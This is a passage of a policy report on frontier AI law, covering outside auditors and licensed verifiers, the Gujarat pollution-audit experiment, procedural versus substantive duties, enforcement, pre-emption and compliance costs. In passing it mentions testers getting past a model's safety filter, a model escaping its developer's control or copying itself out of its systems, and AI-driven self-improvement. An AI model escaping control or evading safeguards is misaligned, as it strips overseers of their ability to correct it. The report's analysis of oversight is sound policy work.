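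Another examiner assesses whether the same model's safeguards are good enough. She tries harder attacks than Tarn did and gets past the filter in 9 of 100 attempts. She also thinks a limit of 2 in 100 is too high for a model that anyone can question all day. She finds the safeguards inadequate, which doesn't contradict the auditor's finding.

The Illinois audit comes close to the second question in one case. If Tarn advertised the 1 in 100 figure knowing the retest was too easy, the auditor could report a misleading statement. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so Tarn would probably pass if its testers honestly disagreed about the test.

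A company can also fail the audit even if its model is harmless, for example by skipping a promised test on a system too weak to help anyone cause harm.

Compliance is much easier to check than adequacy, because the auditor compares records with a promise and doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the state's SB 813 separated the two, with "minimum compliance standards" for legal requirements and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond them.

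### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to certify that they followed their own frameworks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, very large developers would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A developer counts as very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

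Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the verifier must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose one verifier puts the chance that Tarn 4 contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is a tenth of a death, which the benefits of faster drug research could easily outweigh. If another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected toll is ten deaths. There is no record of past attacks to show which estimate is right.

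At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before an official saw them. If Tarn received a report on 1 March, it would have until 15 March to say what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that is enough. By 31 March, Tarn would have to send Commerce the verifier's opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted version of the report. Commerce could read the full version on request and overrule redactions that hide too much.

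The bill also requires a verifier to update findings that go out of date. If a user finds a way past Tarn's filter in May, and the verifier decides that its March approval no longer holds, the verifier must send a supplemental report within seven days.

Tarn could still reject the advice. The bill punishes a developer for not hiring a verifier, withholding records or failing to answer, but it does not list ignoring a recommendation as an offence. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if it sees an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to do so, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

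Each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests, and Commerce would approve the plan only if it found every element adequate. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. That is plausible for test methods, which quickly become outdated, but there is less reason to expect the market to keep verifiers strict, because the developer picks the verifier.

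According to the Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Rep. Lori Trahan's redraft would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A company's plan for Tarn 5 may include little about how much of Tarn 6 it lets Tarn 5 write, so an auditor who checks only the plan could miss this. METR's November report from inside Anthropic is an early example of an assessment of recursive self-improvement, and its heavy redactions suggest that the public versions of these audits may contain little detail.

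### California's evaluators and auditors

Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate examiners but do not require frontier developers to hire them. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to choose and regulate independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, with working groups to help identify standards. A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source.

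An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured somebody and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature dropped this presumption, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The change protects victims from a lenient certifier's mistakes but leaves companies with little to gain from certification except reputation.

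AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. The state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit covered by the law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditing firms may not punish employees for whistleblowing, which gives a junior auditor some protection if she reports that her superior rewrote an unfavorable finding.

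The legislature weakened the law's limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at a company days after signing its audit report. Because AI companies pay high salaries, the prospect of a job could influence a report even if nobody mentions it. A separate rule against interests that impair objectivity might cover the worst cases.

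Both laws may matter more if the legislature adopts the independent verification of frameworks that Newsom envisaged in his September order, because California will already have a system for deciding who can do the verification.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House Accord

In October Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Lau and colleagues. Commerce could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of harming 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, the scale used in SB 53. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

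AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the language displacing state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

The thresholds affect the evaluators as well as the court. Most of what an evaluator finds will fall short of imminent disaster, such as a retest that was too easy or a filter that fails in other languages. An evaluation system is most useful if somebody has to act on such findings, but a power that applies only when 50 deaths are imminent lets the company decide whether to do so.

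The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The commitments do not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. A company could meet the commitment to independent external auditors by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that its oversight team meets every month. The committee may be the accord's best feature, since auditors who report to outsiders have less reason to please management, but a company could dismiss the committee without breaking any law.

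### When the company hires its own auditor

Under the Illinois law, Tarn chooses its auditor, pays her and decides a year later whether to hire her again. Even without a bribe, she has a reason to be lenient, because she knows that a report full of lapses could lose her the next contract to a gentler competitor. The law's payment rule forbids Tarn to offer a bonus for a clean report, but it does not stop Tarn from replacing her.

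Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest ratings later collapsed. But the agencies had also misjudged the housing market, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from how they were paid. A field experiment in India provides clearer evidence about the effect of payment.

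### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

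Researchers put a randomly chosen half of 473 plants under new audit rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not punish an honest report by withholding payment or hiring someone else. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

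Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The cuts came mostly from the worst polluters, which were most likely to face action from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

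The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. It shows that an audit requirement can be nearly useless when companies hire their own auditors, and that a state can fix this without setting new pollution limits.

### What Gujarat implies for AI audits

| | Reformed Gujarat audits | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
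|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | The developer, among licensed verifiers |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce would write |
| Who checks the auditor | Technical staff, by random back-checks | No routine check | Commerce, through licences and repeat assessments when it wants them |
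| Who gets the full findings | The regulator | The developer | The developer and Commerce |

Illinois has nearly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Its main advantage is publication, which lets journalists and rival auditors criticise weak methods if the redactions leave enough to read. An amendment could fix much of the rest at little cost. A separate section of the Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to the state. Illinois could collect the audit fee in the same way and assign the auditor itself.

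The FRONTIER Act does better on checking verifiers' work, because Commerce could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" their findings. In Gujarat, such back-checks were random, so any auditor might face one. If Commerce repeats an assessment only after something goes wrong, a careless verifier can expect to go undetected for years.

Commerce would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. This penalty is severe, but a mistaken approval may never lead to a catastrophe that exposes it, and if it does, the penalty comes too late. The bill also reduces the pressure on verifiers by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade more organisations to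 become verifiers, but it makes repeat checks more important.

Back-checks suit AI tests better than factories in one respect, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, whereas Tarn can keep an exact copy of the model its auditor tested. If the filter really fails in 9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 fair tests of 100 attempts would show one failure or none. So if Tarn's retest found one failure and a back-check finds nine, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and officials should ask how the two tests differed.

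The comparison works less well for judgements of adequacy. The Gujarat staff could take a reading in a chimney and compare it with the auditor's, but no instrument can measure whether Tarn 4's benefits outweigh its risks. Two verifiers may therefore disagree only because they hold different views. Random assignment is also less effective with only a few auditors, each of whom may expect to meet the same developer again. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor would still help in both cases.

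### How many organisations could do it

OpenAI and Anthropic have named only five embedded evaluators between them, and one, METR, works at both companies. Government testers in Washington and London also have relevant skills, but developers cannot hire them as auditors.

The existing supply of auditors is probably enough to begin compliance audits. Brookings estimated that California's similar law covers five to eight companies, which would mean at most eight audits a year in Illinois. Accounting firms already compare records with written promises, and the Illinois law lets them qualify by contracting with technical specialists. California's AB 1405 makes it easier for them to enter the field by exempting licensed accountants from some of its requirements.

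Judging whether safeguards are adequate takes rarer skills, and developers want to hire the people who have them. Apollo's six people at OpenAI study essentially one problem. If verifiers needed a team of that size for each of three risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) at five companies, they would need 90 specialists. This is a rough estimate, since one team might cover several companies in turn.

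Requiring independence shrinks the pool of auditors further, because people learn about frontier models mostly by working at the companies or with their help. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* discusses the new certification scheme alongside METR's use of free OpenAI credits to analyse the Hugging Face records. A nonprofit that needs such credits cannot easily offend the company that provides them. It is unclear whether free credits would count as a "financial interest" in Illinois, or whether Accenture's existing business with Anthropic would. The FRONTIER Act is stricter, requiring verifiers to show independence from the AI industry as a whole.

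The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with capacity for a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. A verifier could subcontract parts of an assessment, for example to a biosecurity group, but would remain responsible for the whole. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

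A legal duty would also create demand for audits, and more firms might train auditors if they could count on the work. Training takes time, and rushing to license verifiers before enough competent people exist could produce reports as uninformative as Gujarat's old audit reports.

Required audits raise the cost of these safeguards. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that officials estimated an earlier version of California's auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, excluding the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry critics have attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Their complaint is weak against a yearly compliance audit, which mostly examines records that Tarn has to keep anyway. It is stronger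 against continuous verification, which would require scarce specialists, deep access to Tarn's systems and its engineers' time all year. The resulting recommendations could also require months of further work on the filter.

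## How much of frontier AI law is procedural, and what enforces it

Almost nine in ten of the duties that the main frontier AI laws place on developers are procedural. The count covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the chapter on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The state laws are almost entirely procedural, while more than a third of the EU chapter's duties are substantive.

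### How the count works

The count includes every provision that requires a developer to do something or forbids it from doing something. It excludes definitions, permissions, encouragement, duties on government agencies and optional routes to compliance. Deadlines, formats, lists of contents, renewals and fees are counted as part of the duty they apply to. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the count divides the copied text at the same points where California's law divides the original.

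Each duty goes into one of six categories:

- **Public notice:** publishing information, not misleading the public, or informing companies that build on the model.
- **Government notice:** routine contact with an authority, including registration.
- **Incident report:** telling an authority about a particular event.
- **Reporter protection:** anything that helps employees raise concerns safely.
- **Outside examination:** hiring an auditor, admitting one, or passing on the audit report.
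- **Substantive:** every duty that fits none of the other five.

A single sentence in each state law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The count lists these as two duties because only publishing the framework is notice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU general-purpose chapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 26 |
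| Government notice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Incident report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Reporter protection | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Outside examination | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Substantive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All duties | 17 | 13 | 23 | 11 | 64 |
| Procedural share | 94% | 92% | 96% | 64% | 89% |

The eight public-notice duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also appear in both other states' laws. A developer must publish a framework, review it every year, publish any changes with reasons, and issue a basic report with each model. Large developers must add risk summaries. A developer must also explain its redactions and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

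New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds registration but contains no whistleblower protection. Illinois's legislation includes both, along with an annual audit. The audit requirement creates five duties: hiring the auditor, supplying the materials, keeping an unredacted report, giving officials access to that report on request, and publishing a redacted version.

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers must also inform companies that build on their models, cooperate with the authorities and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of the most capable models have five more duties: notifying the Commission, evaluating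 the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risk, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattack. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no duties on whistleblowers or outside examination because the Act covers them elsewhere.

Only 28 of the 64 duties, those in California and the EU, apply on 4 December 2026. New York's 13 start on 1 January 2027. Illinois's duties also start then, except for the framework and audit requirements, which start in 2028.

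### The hard cases

The only substantive duty in each of the three state laws is to follow a published framework. This duty can stop a release that would break the developer's own promise, but the developer chose that promise and may change it. The duty could therefore reasonably count as procedural, in which case none of the three laws contains a substantive duty.

Registration could be counted as substantive rather than procedural, since New York and Illinois both word it as a ban on operating without a filed statement. However, neither state lets officials refuse a company on the ground that its model is dangerous. If registration is counted as substantive, the procedural share falls to 85 per cent in New York and 91 per cent in Illinois.

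The EU's most important hard case is the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as quoted in RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, so in practice a company starts by proposing its own, much as it does under the state framework duty. But the Commission can disagree, and under Article 93 of the Act it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model or recall it. No California official has such a power under SB 53, so the EU duty is better classified as substantive.

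The EU's evaluation and copyright duties are also hard to classify. An evaluation produces information without setting a limit, and a copyright policy is a document about complying with existing law. If both of these and the mitigation duty count as procedural, the EU total rises from 7 to 10 out of 11.

The cybersecurity duty would remain substantive because the Act requires adequate protection, whereas the states only require large developers to describe their security practices and follow them. The EU's Code of Practice makes the Act's duty more specific. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must at least defend their models against outside attackers who do not work for a state and against insider threats, including a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems.

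Across all four laws, the procedural share ranges from 86 per cent, if every doubtful duty counts as substantive, to 98 per cent, if they all count as procedural. The result therefore does not depend much on how the doubtful duties are classified.

The count gives every duty the same weight, which is unrealistic. Publishing a model's release date and supported languages counts as one duty, and so does mitigating systemic risk, which could occupy Tarn's researchers for months. Illinois's audit counts five times only because the statute divides it into five parts. The count measures what kinds of duty legislators chose, but not how much work those duties require or how much they improve safety.

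### A small part of AI law

Frontier safety laws are a small part of state AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that 38 states adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025. Only two frontier safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, date from that year. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure includes minor measures and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only in December.

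Laws on particular uses of AI often restrict companies' conduct more directly. Illinois bars employers from using AI in hiring in ways that discriminate against protected groups. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and lets injured users sue.

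The difference is partly due to the harms involved. Legislators can describe a deepfake and meet its victims. To set limits on a frontier model, they would have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much, before anyone has been hurt and with less information than the developer has.

### What happened to the substantive proposals

Legislators have tried several times to limit what frontier developers may release. The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

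| Proposal | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Require the ability to shut a model down; forbid releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Passed in 2024; vetoed by the governor |
| RAISE Act, original text | Forbid releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Signed in December 2025; replaced before it took effect |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down | Not passed |
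| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; main sponsor is rewriting the bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Let a court block a model at the government's request, in narrow cases | Circulated in October 2026; under revision |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibit development of AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks | Proposed in an open letter; in none of the four laws |

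California came closest to a binding limit in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, as a stricter version of SB 53. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security.

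New York's retreat is less well known. The legislature passed a release ban in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. The amendments replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster noted. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

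Shutdown powers were among the most disputed parts of SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included them. But the comparison ends in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face breach. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has since put the idea before Congress, and California's November recommendations include verified shutdown procedures.

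A ban on superintelligence has much less legislative support. The Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for one in October 2025, asking for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Stronger federal intervention is at least conceivable. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing for a planned share sale that some proposed legislation could nationalise frontier systems or require their shutdown.

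The federal government has also restricted frontier models under existing law. According to CSIS, the government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This was a substantive limit on who could use the models, but export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners. The action did not give any agency general authority over a dangerous model sold to Americans.

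### Why procedural rules passed first

CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies had little reason to fight a requirement to publish documents they already published.

The removal of outside audit requirements from both bills supports this explanation, because audits are also procedural but would require companies to do something new. According to CSIS, legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An early version of the RAISE Act also had one, which was dropped after fierce opposition. Both laws kept a lighter requirement that companies disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

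Illinois then passed an audit requirement by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) by Airia, which sells AI governance software. Amendments helped the bill pass. The Daily Herald reported that they clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Lawmakers also delayed the requirement until 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

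Procedural rules also spare legislators from deciding which risks are unreasonable, which they are badly equipped to do. A state that bans models with an "unreasonable" risk needs somebody who can recognise such a risk and defend that judgement in court, whereas a state that requires a report only needs somebody who can check that it arrived.

If legislators mainly lacked information, reports and audits could prepare them to set limits later, but better information alone would not change the outcome if companies mainly blocked whatever would cost them money. There are too few bills to tell which explanation matters more, though New York's reversal points to political pressure. Its legislature had already decided that it could define an unreasonable risk, and it learned little about frontier models in the six months before the governor and lawmakers agreed to remove the ban.

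### Fines and who can bring a case

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53, which reach $1 million per violation. Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, the attorney general sues over the main safety duties, while the agency that administers the law can itself penalise a company that fails to register. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes this arrangement for New York.

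These sums are small for such companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million. State fines could add up because each violation counts separately, but the statutes do not specify whether a company that skips the same promised test for three models has broken its framework once or three times.

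A person hurt by a model cannot sue under the New York or Illinois act, but may still have a negligence claim, since both acts preserve existing rights and remedies. The developer's published framework might support that claim by showing what precautions the company thought necessary. New York's act also preserves the developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm, such as someone who misused the model.

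Employees' rights to enforce their own protection differ between California and Illinois. A covered employee in California can sue for retaliation, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation into SB 315 but left out the provisions on lawsuits. The act's section on fines does not mention retaliation, and under another clause the act creates no private right to sue. An Illinois employee would therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves intact.

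### Staff, budgets and information

A fine deters a company only if somebody is likely to discover the violation. In California, the attorney general brings the cases, but incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to pass them on. Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to both the emergency agency and the attorney general. New York's office must at least consider forwarding the reports it receives.

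The states also fund oversight differently. New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so an office can grow without taking more from the ordinary state budget. SB 53 imposes no such charge and did not itself appropriate any money, so California's emergency office depends on the ordinary state budget for any specialists it needs to read the reports.

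None of the states has much of an enforcement record yet, and New York's office has only just begun hiring. The EU started earlier and has more staff. The Commission has said that the AI Office employs more than 125 people, but many of them promote AI research and adoption or work on other parts of the Act.

State enforcement is limited mainly because officials see mostly what companies send them, and more staff would not change that. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to inspect a developer or demand its test records. A whistleblower can provide the missing information, and in Illinois an auditor may do so from 2028. Without either, an official who suspects that Tarn skipped a test can check only Tarn's own summary.

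### Enforcement so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

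OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, Fortune reported. The company said the framework required those safeguards only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no definitive evidence that this model had both. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No court is known to have ruled on the allegation or found any other breach of SB 53.

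The dispute shows how hard the framework duty can be to enforce even when the facts are public. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to reject the company's reading of its own document. A company that loses such a case, or fears losing one, can rewrite the disputed sentence. But the duty did have some effect, because without a published framework the Midas Project would have had no promise to compare with the release.

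The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's general-purpose chapter on 2 August 2026. Its usual first step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers, so it can penalise a company for hiding a risk without first proving that the model is dangerous. SB 53 gives state officials no equivalent power.

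The most forceful American inquiry so far relies on much older consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies for possible violations. According to Lau and colleagues, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

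The marketing materials could matter most, because if a company advertised safeguards that its internal records show to be weak, the FTC might call the advertisement deceptive regardless of what any frontier law requires. But consumer protection law is a poor substitute for a safety statute, because a company that makes no claims about its safeguards gives the FTC little to compare with its conduct, and an accident with an unreleased model may involve no consumers.

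### What federal pre-emption would change

Congress could displace all three state laws with one statute. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Similarly, California blocks local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois reserves the whole subject to the state.

President Trump's administration favours pre-empting state AI laws and setting a light federal standard. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order then set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would displace burdensome state rules. The executive order can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on states, but it cannot repeal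 SB 53.

Technology trade groups also want a single set of national rules, and Anthropic's draft bill would have displaced some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates worry that Congress will replace state duties with weaker ones or with nothing.

The usual argument for pre-emption, that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, has some force for AI law in general but much less for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using "the same core regulatory template", and the count above shows the same eight public-notice duties in each. Tarn could publish one framework for all three states, but it would still have the inconvenience of different incident deadlines, two registrations and an audit in one state.

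All three state laws let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule that the state has approved. Illinois also lets such a rule replace the rest of its act, but only if the rule requires independent audits.

How federal pre-emption would change the count depends on the bill. A moratorium that covered existing laws without replacing them would remove all 53 state duties and leave the United States with no binding rules written specifically for frontier safety. American developers would still have to follow the EU's rules for models they offer in the EU. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones and added the power to suspend a model. The ten duties that protect employees in California and Illinois might have survived, because the text did not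 list employee protection among the subjects closed to the states. Under Rep. Lori Trahan's planned rewrite, federal law would displace only weaker state rules, so Illinois could keep any audit duty stricter than the federal one.

In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must start again. Democratic leaders could then introduce a version that protects stricter state laws, but they would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is more votes than Democrats have.

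## What the safeguards cost

The paperwork and testing that current American laws add probably cost a large developer a few million dollars a year at most. That is an inference from scattered estimates, because no developer is known to have published its compliance spending. Critics worry more about effects that are harder to measure, such as slower decisions, cautious lawyers and leaked secrets.

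### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Safeguards that cause it | What a developer would bear without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork | Notice, registration, incident reports, internal reporting channels | System cards, internal incident reviews |
| Testing and audits | Outside examination; the EU's evaluation duty | Its own dangerous-capability tests; outside testers it invites |
| Delay | Reviews before release; disputes over an examiner's findings | Extra testing that it chooses to do |
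| Legal exposure | Binding frameworks, bans on false statements, whistleblower protection | Negligence claims, consumer protection law |
| Leaks of secrets | Outside access, published reports, reports by employees | Hacking, departing staff, invited evaluators |

The last column matters because a law costs a company only what it would not have spent anyway. Suppose Tarn spends $5 million testing Tarn 4 because its executives do not want to sell a model that helps poisoners. A new law then requires a public summary, which takes $100,000 of staff time. The law costs Tarn $100,000, not $5.1 million. But if a rival starts releasing untested models, Tarn may want to cut its own tests to keep up. Its published framework promises those tests, so until Tarn changes the framework, the part of the $5 million it would have cut becomes a cost of the law.

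Current laws cause little direct delay because none requires official approval for a release. A waiting period, like the 45 days in Senator Warner's bill, would cause more.

A developer's legal exposure depends partly on how clearly legislators write the law. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, similarly argued in a letter quoted in a California Legislature analysis that SB 53's vague definition of catastrophic risk could penalise developers who act responsibly. Even if the fine is small, a large developer's lawyers might spend weeks deciding whether a release complies.

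The same letter warned that even explaining a redaction could reveal business secrets. California's legislators reduced that risk by keeping some information confidential. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of risk from internal use. According to a CalMatters transcript, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told colleagues that companies would instead send these assessments to the state in confidence. Nobody has published an estimate of what the remaining leaks might cost.

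### Official estimates in the United States

The Commerce Department made the closest thing to an official estimate of what notice costs a frontier developer. It estimated that its proposed 2024 reporting rule would take the newly covered companies, at most 15 of them, a total of 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divides those hours equally among 15 companies and gets 333 each. At $500 an hour, that would be about $167,000 a year per company. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, or $500,000.

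Three industry groups told the department that the estimate was too low. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also wanted companies to report once or twice a year instead of quarterly and to have 60 days to answer follow-up questions (CCIA 2024). The highest figure Rinehart reports, $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, came from the head of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. The top of that range is less than 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the revenue above which California's stricter duties apply.

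Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the first year's work. He presents this as a rough check, and their answers of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours differ fourfold. The 2018 Government Accountability Office review he cites is a better reason to doubt the official figure. It examined 200 federal paperwork estimates and found errors in both directions, including one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

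California's fiscal analyses of SB 53 cover the state's costs, not the companies'. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight posts and outside consultants, according to the California Legislature. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 raised these amounts slightly, to $2.2 million and then $2.1 million, and added two posts and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services. The earlier analysis had left out that office's costs because of late amendments to the bill, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). As of March 2026, the committee had approved neither request.

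Together the two requests total about $2.8 million, or $350,000 to $560,000 for each of the five to eight companies that Brookings expects the law to cover. California's taxpayers pay this cost. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that a civil penalty would more than recover the costs. SB 53's final limit is $1 million per violation, so the state would need about three maximum fines every year to cover them.

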